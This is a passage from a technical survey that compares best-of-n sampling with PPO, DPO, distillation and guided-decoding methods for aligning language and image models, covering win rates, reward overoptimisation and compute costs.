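| Best-of-1,024 | 50.7% | 45.0% | 56% |
| PPO | 55.1% | 46.8% | 61% |

DPO was tested only in the simulation, where it and PPO both had a win rate of 46.8%. In the human evaluation, PPO led best-of-1,024 by 4.4 points. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so this lead is less than two standard errors of the difference. PPO was probably better, but the gap could be due to chance.

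Going from 16 to 1,024 samples took 64 times the compute and did not improve the win rate. Win rates rose with optimisation up to a point and then fell, the usual sign of overoptimisation. PPO beat best-of-n at every n tested, with best-of-16 in second place, so there may be no n at which best-of-n with this selector matches PPO.

The compute multiples are smaller than n because PPO made the responses longer. The reference policy's responses averaged 278 characters and PPO's averaged 637. (Dubois and colleagues give the second figure in tokens, but the 300-token limit rules that out.) The prompts are short, and the generating and scoring models each have 7 billion parameters, so scoring takes about as much compute as generation. Best-of-16 therefore takes about 14 times the compute of one PPO response, and best-of-1,024 takes about 900 times. If the responses were equally long, the multiples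 would be about 32 and 2,000.

Longer responses may also explain some of the gain over the reference policy, for both PPO and best-of-n. The crowdworkers tended to prefer longer responses, and the reward model learned from such preferences. Best-of-16 roughly doubled the average length, to 570 characters.

The ranking also changed with the quality of the preference data. When Dubois and colleagues used a single GPT-4 prompt both to supply the training preferences and to judge the outputs, best-of-1,024 beat PPO by a wide margin, contrary to the results with people. A single GPT-4 label differed from the majority 10% of the time, compared with 35% for a human label, and overoptimisation disappeared. With more consistent labels, the reward model makes fewer errors, so a large n is less likely to select a response that the model overrates. A simulated trial like this can therefore make best-of-n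 with many samples look better than it would with human preferences.

Several differences could explain why best-of-n won in 2021 and PPO won in 2023. Repeated attempts help more with web browsing than with a request for toys. The 2021 reward model was also 25 times larger and learned from more comparisons, so it could withstand more optimisation. PPO may have been better tuned in 2023, because Dubois and colleagues could easily search for settings in simulation, whereas a single PPO iteration at 175 billion parameters took hours. The source of the reward model's training data is a weaker explanation, because PPO won in 2023 even though all of the comparisons came from the reference policy's own responses.

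### DPO and a GPT-4 judge

Summaries of Reddit posts became a common test after Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected over 64,000 human comparisons of them in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter PPO policy to those the original posters wrote 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n, but to compare scoring rules. Selecting by ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap, stopped improving the summaries sooner and at a lower quality than selecting by a reward model. Tuning their larger policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, took about 320 GPU-days.

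Rafailov and colleagues used these comparisons in 2023 to train DPO and PPO policies from the same 6-billion-parameter model, GPT-J. GPT-4 judged each method's summaries against the human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, both at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. DPO's highest win rate also exceeded best-of-n's, which the appendix reports for n up to 128.

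Best-of-n can't use temperature 0, since all n samples would be identical. It has to sample the reference policy at a higher temperature, where the average summary is often worse. Dubois and colleagues likewise raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 for best-of-n to get more varied responses. The tuned policy can use whichever temperature suits it. This choice mattered a lot for PPO in this summarization trial, where its win rate could fall to that of the untuned GPT-J at high temperatures.

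For summaries, the compute of best-of-n depends mostly on whether the reward model processes the post again for each candidate. With a 300-token post, 40-token summaries and a reward model as large as the policy, generating 128 candidates takes about 16 times the compute of generating one summary. Scoring them adds another 128 times the compute of one summary if the reward model reprocesses the post each time, but only about 16 times if it caches the post.

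The GPT-4 judge was sensitive to its instructions. In a direct comparison of DPO with PPO, 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students, preferred DPO in 58% of 272 judgments. When the prompt asked for a precise and concise summary, GPT-4 preferred DPO 54% of the time, matching the odds conversion from 61% and 57%. When the prompt asked only which summary covered the important points better, GPT-4 preferred DPO 47% of the time. Yet GPT-4 agreed with the volunteers on slightly more individual pairs with the second prompt, 70% against 67%. Its mistakes with that prompt tended to favour long, repetitive summaries, so they didn't cancel out in the win rate.

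The second trial used Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the dataset's preferred responses, then trained the resulting reference policy with DPO. GPT-4 compared each method's responses with the preferred responses in the test data. Best-of-n levelled off at about 64 to 128 samples, and DPO matched or beat best-of-128.

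Rafailov and colleagues had no working PPO policy to compare with DPO. They tried a public one but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned Pythia model, so they used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO. That substitution is doubtful because best-of-n did better than reinforcement learning in one of the two earlier trials and worse in the other. The result is better read as a comparison of DPO with best-of-128.

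With the running example's lengths and a reward model as large as the policy, best-of-128 takes about 205 times as much compute per response as DPO. One pass of DPO training over the dataset's 170,000 pairs takes about as much compute as generating 1.4 million responses, including the compute for the reference policy's probabilities. DPO uses less total compute than best-of-128 after about 6,700 responses, or after about 1,700 if best-of-128 also requires training a reward model on the same pairs.

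Some of GPT-4's judgments are wrong. For the question "what is 7 plus 2", the dataset's preferred response was "11", while the DPO policy answered nine and then rambled about an invented method for learning arithmetic. GPT-4 chose 11 and called it accurate. Such errors affect DPO and best-of-n alike when both are compared with the same opponent, but they make a difference of a few points in win rate less meaningful.

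The Pythia and GPT-J trials are three years old, and their judge, a March 2023 version of GPT-4, is older than any model now used as a benchmark. The 2025 trial by Brown and colleagues compared two training algorithms with each other. Bhatnagar's 2026 trial had people judge best-of-16 against a tuned model, but the outputs were images. Reward models and reinforcement learning algorithms have changed since 2023, so the rankings from the two older text trials may not hold for a current chat model.

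### Several samples for the tuned policy

In the 2023 trials, each tuned policy wrote one response per prompt, while best-of-n drew between 16 and 1,024. A developer with enough compute to draw 16 responses from the reference policy can also draw 16 from the tuned one. Comparing the two policies at the same number of samples would show whether tuning is still worthwhile at a fixed inference budget.

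Nakano and colleagues compared PPO with best-of-n and found that PPO helped slightly when each policy gave a single answer, but that combining the two was little better than best-of-n alone. They suggest that this is because both methods exploit the same reward model, which is easy to overoptimise. PPO also makes a policy's answers more alike, so best-of-n has less variety to choose from.

In Bhatnagar's experiments with image generators, by contrast, best-of-16 raised the tuned model's pass rate by almost ten points. The selector was a different model from the reward used in tuning, so it could catch errors that remained after tuning. When the same reward model is used for both tuning and selection, selection mostly repeats the optimisation already done in tuning. Developers who plan to combine tuning with best-of-n would probably gain more from a second, independent reward model than from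 drawing more samples, though none of these trials varied the selector alone.

### Training a policy to imitate best-of-n

A policy that perfectly imitated best-of-n would have an exchange rate of n by construction.

The simplest form of this distillation is to fine-tune the reference policy on the winning responses. Dubois and colleagues tested this as "expert iteration". Their crowdworkers gave the fine-tuned model a 45.7% win rate against Davinci003, compared with 44.3% for the reference policy and 50.7% for best-of-1,024. Fine-tuning therefore achieved about a fifth of the gain from best-of-1,024 with human raters, and about three fifths in simulation. Gui and colleagues also found only a marginal improvement from fine-tuning on winners, although in theory the method reaches the best-of-n policy given unlimited data.

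One likely reason is that a winner looks much like any other sample. Best-of-8 differs from the reference policy by at most 1.2 nats per response, while a response of a few hundred tokens may have hundreds of nats of randomness in its wording. Fine-tuning on the winner alone raises the probability of all that wording, without distinguishing the parts that made it win.

Gui and colleagues' method, BoNBoN, therefore also uses the worst of the n samples. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response that beats a share u of reference responses by $nu^{n-1}$. The average of log u is −1/n for the best of n samples and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst. A policy that matches best-of-n must therefore raise the best sample's log probability, relative to the worst sample's, by an average of

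$$(n-1)\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{n-1}\right)$$

For n = 8 the target is about 18.1 nats. The training objective penalises the squared distance from this target, and BoNBoN combines that objective with fine-tuning on the winners. Developers tune β in DPO, but here the choice of n fixes the equivalent setting.

Gui and colleagues report that on the Anthropic dialogue task with n = 8, the trained policy effectively mimics best-of-8, for which theory predicts an 88.9% win rate. It reached a much higher win rate than other training methods that changed response length equally little. Their definition of win rate uses the same reward to select responses and to judge them, so the result wouldn't reveal the reward's mistakes. The expert-iteration result, which relies on human judges, is much less encouraging.

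Gui and colleagues describe best-of-8 as barely changing response length, but in the trial by Dubois and colleagues, best-of-16 doubled it. Both findings can hold because best-of-n changes whatever qualities the selector rewards. A selector trained on the preferences of people who like long answers will pick long ones, and a policy trained to imitate those picks will write long answers too.

Training a model to imitate best-of-8 can quickly save more compute than it uses. In the running example, best-of-8 takes 13 times the compute of one response, and training on the best and worst samples adds about 8 more, for a total of about 21 per training prompt. Serving the trained model instead of best-of-8 then saves 12 per response, so one pass of training recovers its compute once users have requested about 1.7 responses for every training prompt.

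Two other methods from 2024, BOND and variational best-of-n, also train a policy toward the best-of-n distribution. Variational best-of-n minimises the KL divergence from the policy to that distribution, and BOND minimises the Jeffreys divergence between the two.

BOND can also reach a large n in small steps. If a policy already matches best-of-n, the best of m samples from it has the same distribution as best-of-mn from the original reference policy. Three rounds of imitating best-of-4 would therefore reach best-of-64 with 12 samples per prompt instead of 64, if each round were exact. This saves compute but doesn't protect against errors in the reward model, because the policy also learns to return any flawed responses that best-of-64 would return.

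### Training for the best of several samples

Inference-aware fine-tuning instead trains the policy for use with best-of-n. Nakano and colleagues proposed adapting reinforcement learning this way in 2021, after seeing PPO reduce the variety of answers.

Suppose a user reports a bug that has two plausible fixes. The first works in 60% of cases and the second in the other 40%. The policy can't tell which fix will work, but the selector can, because it runs the user's tests. A policy trained for single responses learns to always write the first fix, so it is right 60% of the time however many samples the developer draws. A policy that writes each fix half the time is right 50% of the time with one sample and 94% of the time with four. An ordinary trial compares single responses, so it would favor the first policy even if the developer plans to draw four samples and select among them.

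The training signal changes accordingly. Write π for the policy, and let u(y) now be the share of the policy's own responses that y beats. With no ties, the update that reinforces a winning response y follows the gradient of

$$\log \pi(y\mid x)+(n-1)\log u(y)$$

The first term appears in ordinary reinforcement learning and makes the winner more probable. The second makes responses that would have beaten it less probable. When a bad response wins because the selector overrates it, the signs reverse and the policy learns to write it less often. This can correct the selector's mistakes, but only if the training reward comes from a more reliable source, such as human ratings or a larger reward model. If the selector also supplies the training reward, a response it overrates counts as a success and becomes more common.

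## Guided search compared with best-of-n and with tuned models

Best-of-n scores only complete responses, so it uses much of its compute to finish text that had already gone wrong after a few sentences. Guided search scores earlier and uses the remaining tokens on text that looks promising. In favourable cases, it matches the quality of a best-of-n run many times larger while generating only as many tokens as a smaller run. It needs a scorer that can judge the quality of the finished response from a fragment, and scorers often can't. In a 2026 test, plain best-of-n gave better responses than three token-level methods, though it probably used far more compute than the strongest of them. Two other guided methods beat DPO-tuned models on average, and one of them runs on top of a DPO-tuned model.

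### Guiding single tokens

ARGS (2024) and reward-augmented decoding (2023) are two methods for token-level guidance. They give each candidate for the next token the score

$$\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{1:t-1})+w\,r(x,y_{1:t})$$

where $y_{1:t}$ is the response up to and including the new token, and w is the weight of the reward. Suppose the policy gives one token a probability of 60% and another 30%. Their log probabilities differ by 0.69. If the reward model scores the text one point higher with the less probable token, the method picks that token whenever w is above 0.69.

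The score resembles the exponentially tilted policy from the section on theory, with w in place of 1/β, but that policy tilts whole responses. Tilting single tokens correctly would require averaging over every possible continuation of the response, which is impossible in practice. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls token-level guidance a heuristic, whereas its guarantees apply to methods that sample complete responses.

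Token-level guidance is practical only if the reward model keeps a cache (see the section on compute). Reward-augmented decoding uses a reward model that processes text in one direction, so adding a token never changes the results for earlier ones and the cache stays valid. A scorer that rates every possible next token in a single pass reduces compute further. It processes each generated token once, so if it is as large as the generator, the total is twice the compute of generating one response without guidance.

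### Choosing among blocks

Blockwise selection keeps the best of several versions of each block of text and continues from there. Controlled Decoding (2023) trains a scorer for partial responses that can guide the choice of single tokens or blocks. If the block is as long as the response, blockwise selection is the same as best-of-n.

Suppose a response has six blocks, and each block is good half of the time, independently of the others. On average, one response in 64 has six good blocks, so best-of-4 finds one 6% of the time. Blockwise selection with four versions of each block generates the same number of tokens. At each block, at least one of the four versions is good 93.75% of the time, so all six blocks are good 68% of the time. Best-of-n needs 73 samples to match that rate.

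Guided search improves on best-of-n by combining good blocks from different drafts, which best-of-n can't do. The gain shrinks when the quality of one block depends on another, and it disappears when a response is good or bad only as a whole.

When blockwise selection matches a larger best-of-n, it also moves further from the reference policy. Choosing among four versions of a block adds at most 0.64 nats of KL divergence, by the best-of-4 formula, so six blocks add at most 3.8 nats. Best-of-n reaches 3.8 nats at about n = 120. Blockwise selection therefore needs fewer samples but does not necessarily reduce KL, and developers can use much less compute to reach the range where overoptimisation starts.

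### Scoring unfinished text

In the six-block example, the scorer identifies a good block as soon as it appears, but real openings are harder to judge. Suppose half of a policy's answers start with a confident conclusion, which leads to a correct answer 40% of the time, and half start with a careful setup, which leads to one 80% of the time. Each answer has two blocks, and the method draws four versions of each block.

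| Method, same number of generated tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One response from the reference policy | 60% |
| Blockwise, scorer prefers the confident opening | 88% |
| Best-of-4, complete responses scored correctly | 97% |
| Blockwise, scorer knows which opening ends better | 99% |

A reward model trained on complete responses might well score the confident opening higher, because a setup without a conclusion looks like a poor answer. Blockwise selection then does worse than best-of-4, even though the reward model scores the second block perfectly.

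Chittepu and colleagues use this problem to explain why some token-level methods do better than others. ARGS scores fragments with a reward model trained on complete responses. PARGS, a later variant, trains a reward model on fragments, but gives each fragment the preference label of the response it came from. If people preferred response A to response B because of A's last paragraph, the labels on the two responses' first paragraphs are arbitrary. Controlled Decoding trains its scorer to predict the reward that a response will get once the policy has finished it.

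That training takes compute. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the reference policy writes several responses to each training prompt (ten in their experiments), and the reward model scores each one. The scorer then learns to predict the final score from every point in the response. Collecting this data takes as much compute as running best-of-10 on every training prompt, and training the scorer takes more. The scorer's predictions also assume that the reference policy will finish the response, but guided search will finish it differently.

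### Dropping weak candidates early

Scoring partial responses can also reduce the compute that best-of-n needs. Speculative rejection, a method from 2024, starts many responses, scores them partway through and stops the lowest-scoring ones. It doesn't replace the responses it stops, so the one it returns is from the original n.

Suppose the method starts sixteen responses to a 200-token prompt, and a full response is 300 tokens long. It keeps the best eight after 100 tokens and the best four after 200, so it generates 1,600 + 800 + 400 = 2,800 response tokens. Best-of-16 generates 4,800, which would be enough for the method to start with 27 responses.

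The overall compute savings from early stopping depend on whether the reward model has a cache. With a 7-billion-parameter generator and a reward model of the same size, generation takes 6 times the compute of one tuned response, compared with 10 for best-of-16. A reward model with a cache adds another 6, for a total of 12, compared with 20 for best-of-16. Without a cache, the reward model starts from the prompt at every check and processes 10,000 tokens, compared with 8,000 for best-of-16. Both methods then take 26 times the compute of one response, so early stopping saves nothing.

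Early stopping can also discard the best candidate. If that candidate ranks in the top half 90% of the time at each of the two checks, it survives both 81% of the time. Otherwise the user gets the best of the remaining four.

### Redrawing part of a response

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, avoid scoring fragments altogether. Their method, QAlign, repeatedly revises a complete response:

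1. The reference policy writes a first response.
2. The method picks a random position in the current response, and the policy rewrites everything from there to the end.
3. The reward model scores the new version, and the method accepts or rejects it at random. The probability of acceptance is

$$\min\left\{1,\;e^{(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})/\beta}\,\frac{N_{\text{old}}}{N_{\text{new}}}\right\}$$

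where $N_{\text{old}}$ and $N_{\text{new}}$ are the lengths of the two versions. After a rejection, the old version counts again as the next sample.

If both versions are equally long, the method always accepts a new version that scores higher, and with β = 0.5 it accepts one that scores 0.5 lower 37% of the time. Faria and Smith show that, as the number of steps grows, the samples from this Markov chain Monte Carlo method converge to the exponentially tilted policy, which PPO and DPO approximate by training.

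For questions with a definite answer, QAlign takes a majority vote over all the samples in the chain. For open-ended text, it returns the sample that shares the most words with the others on average. Because QAlign doesn't return the highest-scoring sample, a single overrated response is unlikely to be chosen.

The first response takes N tokens. Each of the T − 1 later steps starts at a random position and rewrites half of the response on average, so the total is

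$$N+(T-1)\frac N2=\frac{(T+1)N}{2}$$

With T = 16 and N = 300 this is 2,550 tokens, compared with 4,800 for sixteen independent responses. Faria and Smith describe this as roughly half the FLOPs, but they count only generation. In the running example, generation takes 5.5 times the compute of one response. The reward model takes another 5.5 if it keeps a cache and 16 if it doesn't. The total is 11 with a cache and 21.5 without, compared with 20 and 26 for best-of-16. The saving is about half if the reward model reuses its work on the unchanged part of the response, and 17% otherwise.

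These tokens produce less variety than independent samples do. In a 300-token response, only one step in ten starts within the first 30 tokens. Faria and Smith chose β so that the method accepts about half of the new versions. If that rate is the same at every position, about 46% of 16-step chains never change their first 30 tokens. The steps also have to run one after another. Hardware that can generate sixteen responses in parallel finishes best-of-16 in the time it takes to generate 300 tokens, while QAlign has to generate 2,550 in sequence.

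### Drafting with a smaller model

Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, reduce waiting time by having a small model write the candidates. They work on mathematics and science problems, one reasoning step at a time. The small model drafts n versions of the next step, and the large model calculates how probable each draft is under its own distribution. Each draft then gets an adjusted reward,

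$$\tilde r=r+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{large}}}{\pi_{\text{small}}}$$

The paper's β is the inverse of the β used here. The second term favours drafts that the large model is more likely to write. The method samples a draft with probability proportional to $e^{\tilde r/\beta}$. If that draft's adjusted reward is below a threshold, the large model writes n versions itself, and the method chooses among those.

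Geuter and colleagues compared this with soft best-of-n, which makes the same kind of random choice but has the large model write every version. Both methods used the same 7-billion-parameter reward model to choose between steps, and the researchers measured accuracy against an answer key. With a small model of 1.7 billion parameters, a large one of 14 billion and n = 16, the guided method wrote 51% more steps per second but was 3% less accurate in relative terms. Across the settings they timed, it reduced the total time per problem by up to 28%.

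The method is faster but uses more FLOPs. At one unit per billion parameters, each draft token takes 1.7 units for the small model, 14 for the large model's check and 7 for the reward model. The large model also rewrites the 8.5% of steps that the method rejects, which brings the average to 24.5 units, compared with 21 when the large model writes everything. Solutions also had 11% more steps. If steps are equally long, the guided method used about 29% more FLOPs per problem than soft best-of-n. It is still faster because a model can check a whole draft in one parallel pass but must write one token by token.

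Geuter and colleagues also prove that the version without the rejection step approaches the large model's tilted policy as n grows. For rewards between 0 and 1, the number of samples in their bound includes a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$, and they used a β of 0.05. By this bound, getting within one nat of that policy would take more than $10^{17}$ drafts per step, even if the two models were identical. The bound is probably very pessimistic, since accuracy was good at n = 16, but it can't explain why.

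### Compute in the running example

The table puts the methods on the same footing, using the running example with a 7-billion-parameter scorer that either keeps a cache or doesn't.

| Method | With cache, as a multiple of one tuned response | Without cache |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 20 | 26 |
| Token-level guidance, ten candidates scored separately | 7 | 2,100 |
| Token-level guidance, all candidates scored in one pass | 2 | 210 |
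| Blockwise, sixteen versions of six blocks | 20 | 82 |
| Best-of-16 with early stopping | 12 | 26 |
| QAlign, sixteen steps | 11 | 21.5 |

With a cache, no guided method in the table uses more compute than best-of-16. Without one, token-level and blockwise guidance use far more. A fair test would therefore compare the guided methods with best-of-n at very different values of n. Even best-of-2, at 3.2 times the compute of one response with full caching, takes more than the kind of token-level guidance that uses the least compute.

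### Token-level guidance in recent tests

Wang and colleagues reran ARGS and Controlled Decoding on two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3, with prompts from Anthropic's dialogue dataset and a set of Reddit questions. The reward models had about 8 billion parameters. ARGS raised the average reward in all four combinations of model and dataset. Controlled Decoding raised it for Qwen3 but did not improve on the reference policy for Llama 3 on either dataset. The same reward model guided and scored the text, so these results may overstate the true gain.

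ARGS took an average of 14 seconds per prompt. Wang and colleagues did not include best-of-n or a tuned policy in their main comparison. They tried to improve the reward passed to the guided methods by squeezing it into a fixed range around a threshold chosen for each prompt. This raised the average reward further, and GPT-4 judged the new version at least as good as the original in 59% to 75% of comparisons. That measure counts ties as successes, so two identical methods would also score above 50%, and the real improvement is smaller than it looks.

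Chittepu and colleagues compared token-level methods with both best-of-n and tuned policies. They fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models and tried to make them helpful without being harmful. Best-of-n and the token-level methods used the same combined score, a reward for helpfulness minus a weighted cost for harm. The calibration runs used best-of-20. The tuned policies were Safe-RLHF, which adds a limit on harm to RLHF, and SafeDPO, a version of DPO with the same aim. Two separate 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-4o mini judged the responses to 1,024 prompts.

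The 7-billion-parameter judges rated Safe-RLHF best overall. Among the methods that left the Llama weights unchanged, they found that best-of-n with the calibrated weight on harm had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. They rated it more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. They rated the three token-level methods, ARGS, PARGS and Controlled Decoding, less harmful than the reference policy but also less helpful. GPT-4o mini also rated Safe-RLHF best, with best-of-n about level with SafeDPO, and it rated Controlled Decoding above ARGS and PARGS.

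This is the closest thing here to a critical replication, and it favours plain best-of-n. But best-of-n used about 17 times as much compute as Controlled Decoding, assuming the reward and cost models are each as large as the policy and don't use caching. In the running example, best-of-20 then takes about 52 times the compute of one response. Controlled Decoding takes about 3 times, because Chittepu and colleagues built it with scorers that rate all next tokens in one pass. With Controlled Decoding's compute, a developer could generate only one response from the reference policy, which was more helpful and more harmful.

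The result is stronger evidence against ARGS. With ten candidates per token and two scorers, ARGS takes about 14 times the compute of generating one response if the scorers keep a cache and about 4,200 times if they don't. Without a cache, ARGS takes about 80 times the compute of best-of-20, which gave better responses.

### Guided methods and DPO

Faria and Smith compared QAlign directly with a DPO-tuned model, using the Tülu 3 family, whose developers have published every stage of training. The reference policy, the DPO policy and the reward model each have 8 billion parameters, and the DPO policy and the reward model were trained on the same preference data. Every method drew 1,024 samples per prompt. The tests were GSM8K, MATH500 (500 harder mathematics problems), MMLU-Redux (academic knowledge questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite a false answer) and IFEval (following precise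 instructions).

| Policy and method | MATH500 | TruthfulQA | IFEval | Average of all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, best-of-n | 31.6% | 45.3% | 59.3% | 53.5% |
| Reference, majority voting | 49.4% | 43.7% | 72.6% | 62.3% |
| Reference, QAlign | 58.0% | 51.5% | 75.4% | 67.1% |
| DPO, majority voting | 55.8% | 45.4% | 76.2% | 65.6% |

QAlign averaged 13.6 points higher than best-of-n, but most of the difference has little to do with how QAlign generates its samples. Majority voting on ordinary samples, which uses no reward model, already beat best-of-n by 8.8 points. The remaining 4.8 points come from sampling closer to the tilted policy.

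Faria and Smith also report that best-of-n's accuracy peaked at a lower budget and then fell because of overoptimisation. They show why QAlign avoids this. If the scores are roughly normal with standard deviation σ, best-of-n behaves like a tilted policy whose KL penalty β shrinks as n grows, from about 0.62σ at n = 16 to 0.32σ at n = 1,024. Going from 16 to 1,024 samples is therefore like halving the penalty. QAlign keeps β fixed, so more steps bring it closer to one fixed policy.

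In a separate test on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B wrote up to 4,096 solutions per problem. Faria and Smith built the reward model from the same model and trained it on correct and incorrect solutions. Best-of-n was ahead of QAlign at first, but then its accuracy fell. On a version of the dataset with altered numbers and irrelevant details, QAlign only matched majority voting, and needed a lot of compute to do so. A developer with a modest budget and a good reward model could therefore still do better with best-of-n.

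QAlign beat the DPO policy by an average of 1.5 points across five tests. It was 6.1 points ahead on TruthfulQA and 2.2 ahead on MATH500, but the DPO policy was ahead on the other three by 0.1 to 0.8 points. Such small differences could easily be noise, so the two were probably about level, with QAlign better on the misleading questions in TruthfulQA.

They also used about the same amount of compute. Each QAlign step generates half a response and scores it, which takes as much compute as generating one full response from the DPO policy if the reward model keeps a cache, and about 2.2 times as much if it doesn't. Faria and Smith estimate that the DPO training run took about $1.75\times10^{19}$ FLOPs, and they leave it out of their plots. At the running example's lengths, that is enough compute to answer about 3,600 prompts with 1,024 samples each. But QAlign needs a reward model trained on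 the same data, and that training takes a similar amount of compute, so leaving out training does not bias the comparison much.

The comparison gives little information about a service that generates one response per prompt, because QAlign with a single step just samples from the reference policy, whereas the DPO policy improves every response, including the first.

The method in *Alignment-Aware Decoding* uses far less compute, and it builds on a DPO-tuned model instead of replacing it. At each token, it runs both the DPO policy and the reference policy. It discards tokens much less probable than the DPO policy's first choice, then picks the remaining token whose probability DPO raised by the largest factor. For example, if DPO raised one token from 50% to 55% and another from 10% to 25%, ordinary decoding at temperature 0 picks the first, while this method picks the second if it passes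 the filter. The ratio of the two policies' probabilities acts as a token-level reward, so the method needs no separate scorer.

Running two models takes twice the compute of generating one response with a tuned model, so the paper uses best-of-2 as an equal-compute baseline. Across six datasets and four models, the smallest with 0.6 billion parameters, the method beat best-of-2 in 59% to 95% of comparisons and the DPO policy at temperature 0 in 60% to 99%. It also had a higher average score in every case under an oracle reward that stands in for the gold reward.

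The result is stronger when the reward model's compute is counted. With a shared prompt and a reward model as large as the policy, best-of-2 takes 3.6 times the compute of one response without caching and 3.2 times with it, so the guided method won with less compute. But best-of-2 is a weak baseline, because even with a perfect selector it would beat a single sample only two times in three. The guided method also pushes every token in the direction that DPO training favoured, which could exaggerate any unintended preference DPO learned, such as one for long answers. An oracle with the same preference would score the exaggerated responses higher, so a test with human judges would be more convincing.

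## Studies that measure how many base samples one tuned sample is worth

Most of the trials above fixed n in advance and compared the quality of the responses. A few studies instead raise n until the untuned model matches the tuned one. This takes about 8 samples for images, tens or hundreds for mathematics, and at least a million for programs that draw pictures. Part of this spread arises because some studies compare n untuned samples with one tuned sample, while others compare n of each.

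### Exchange rates and crossing points

The exchange rate is the number of base-model samples that one tuned-model sample is worth. The *crossing point* is the n at which the base model overtakes the tuned model when both get n samples.

Suppose that 80% of the problems in a test are ordinary and the rest are hard. On each try, the untuned model solves an ordinary problem 20% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time. The tuned model solves an ordinary problem 60% of the time but has lost the ability to solve hard ones. The table assumes a perfect selector, which returns a correct answer whenever the samples include one.

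| Samples per problem | Untuned model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4% | 48.0% |
| 4 | 48.8% | 78.0% |
| 13 | 80.2% | 80.0% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 80.0% |

Four untuned samples match one tuned sample, so the exchange rate is 4. The crossing point, where the two models do equally well with the same number of samples each, is 13. With a perfect selector, extra samples never make a model worse, so the crossing point can't be lower than the exchange rate and may be far higher. Some pairs of models never cross because the tuned model solves everything the untuned one can, but even then a few untuned samples may match one tuned sample.

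*Pass@k* is the share of problems with at least one correct answer among k samples. It equals the accuracy of best-of-k with a perfect selector.

### An exchange rate for image generators

Bhatnagar directly measured how many samples from an untuned model one sample from its tuned version is worth. The untuned model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, has about 2.5 billion parameters. The tuned model is a public version that its developers trained with Flow-GRPO, an adaptation of GRPO to image generators. The training reward came from GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions. The 398 test prompts have the same plain wording as GenEval's, such as "a photo of a green laptop left of a pink pizza". 258 of them describe harder combinations of objects that the reward's detector can recognise, and the other 140 use everyday objects that it can't.

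Bhatnagar fixed the selector, the value of n and the main test in a written plan before generating any test images. To keep the comparison fair to the untuned model, the plan also set a rule for choosing that model's settings to suit best-of-16. Each model then generated 32 images per prompt, and Bhatnagar averaged the result for each n over all possible subsets of n images, as OpenAI's estimator does. This gave an exchange rate of 7.5 with a perfect selector (95% interval 5.9 to 10.0).

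That is more than you would estimate from the two models' average accuracies, 41.2% and 68.0%. If the untuned model had a 41.2% chance of getting each prompt right, at least one of three images would be correct 80% of the time. But it gets some prompts right almost every time and others almost never, and extra images help mainly with the prompts in between.

The exchange rate was similar for other generators, at 6.4 for FLUX.1-dev (another image model), 8.7 for a second Flow-GRPO version of Stable Diffusion, and 5.2 for DiffusionNFT, a different training method. But DiffusionNFT generates an image in about half the GPU time, so 5.2 untuned images take as long as about ten tuned ones. The exchange rate also rises with the number of tuned images. Two tuned images were worth 15.6 untuned ones, and four were worth more than 32.

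The untuned model never caught up with the tuned one with a selector that a developer could use. Bhatnagar's main selector was the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3.5, which answered one yes-or-no question about whether each image matched the prompt. Best-of-16 took 16.4 times the GPU time and still scored 9.3 points below one tuned image, and best-of-32 scored only 1.5 points higher than best-of-16. At least one of the 16 untuned images was correct on 75.6% of prompts, but the selector picked a correct one on only 58.8%.

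No other selector did much better, and some did worse. Versions of InternVL3.5 with 14 and 38 billion parameters reached 61.8% and 59.6%. PickScore, a reward model for human preferences between images, reached only 46.5%. The GenEval reward can score only prompts with objects it recognises, and on those it reached 43.2%, compared with 46.0% for InternVL3.5. The tuned model was trained on the GenEval reward, so a score can be a good training signal but a poor selector. Selecting with InternVL3.5 also improved the tuned model's results, which reached 77.8% with best-of-16.

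Selection was easier in a separate test of 200 prompts that each asked for a piece of text in the image. The selector was text-recognition software that compared the text in each image with the requested text. With this selector, the untuned model needed 5.6 images per prompt to match a version tuned for the task, compared with 3.3 with a perfect selector. A vision-language model was the only judge of these images.

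According to the owner of the Flow-GRPO code, training took about 2,000 GPU-hours. By Bhatnagar's timings, the tuned model uses less total compute than best-of-16, with training included, only after about 267,000 prompts. Stopping weak candidates early, as speculative rejection does for text, would raise that number. The best early-stopping setting matched full best-of-16 while taking 53% as long, but Bhatnagar identified it only after seeing the test results. The setting chosen in advance lost 7.2 points.

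### Prompts with and without a position

The average is 7.5, but the number differs widely between prompts. A fifth of the prompts specify a position, such as one object to the left of another. For each prompt, people looked through up to eight images from the untuned model until they found a correct one, and judged one image from the tuned model. The table shows how often they found a correct image.

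| Judged by people | All 398 prompts | 319 without a position | 79 with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| One untuned image | 58.0% | 65.8% | 26.6% |
| Three untuned images, person selects | 68.3% | 76.2% | 36.7% |
| Eight untuned images, person selects | 79.1% | 85.9% | 51.9% |
| Eight untuned images, automatic judges select | 69.8% | 76.2% | 44.3% |
| One tuned image | 79.1% | 75.9% | 92.4% |

For prompts that don't ask for a position, three untuned images are worth one tuned image. For prompts that do, eight are far from enough. None of the eight images was correct for 38 of these 79 prompts, so no selector could have helped. The overall tie at eight images depends on the test's mix of prompts. If 40% of them asked for a position, eight untuned images would be about 10 points behind one tuned image.

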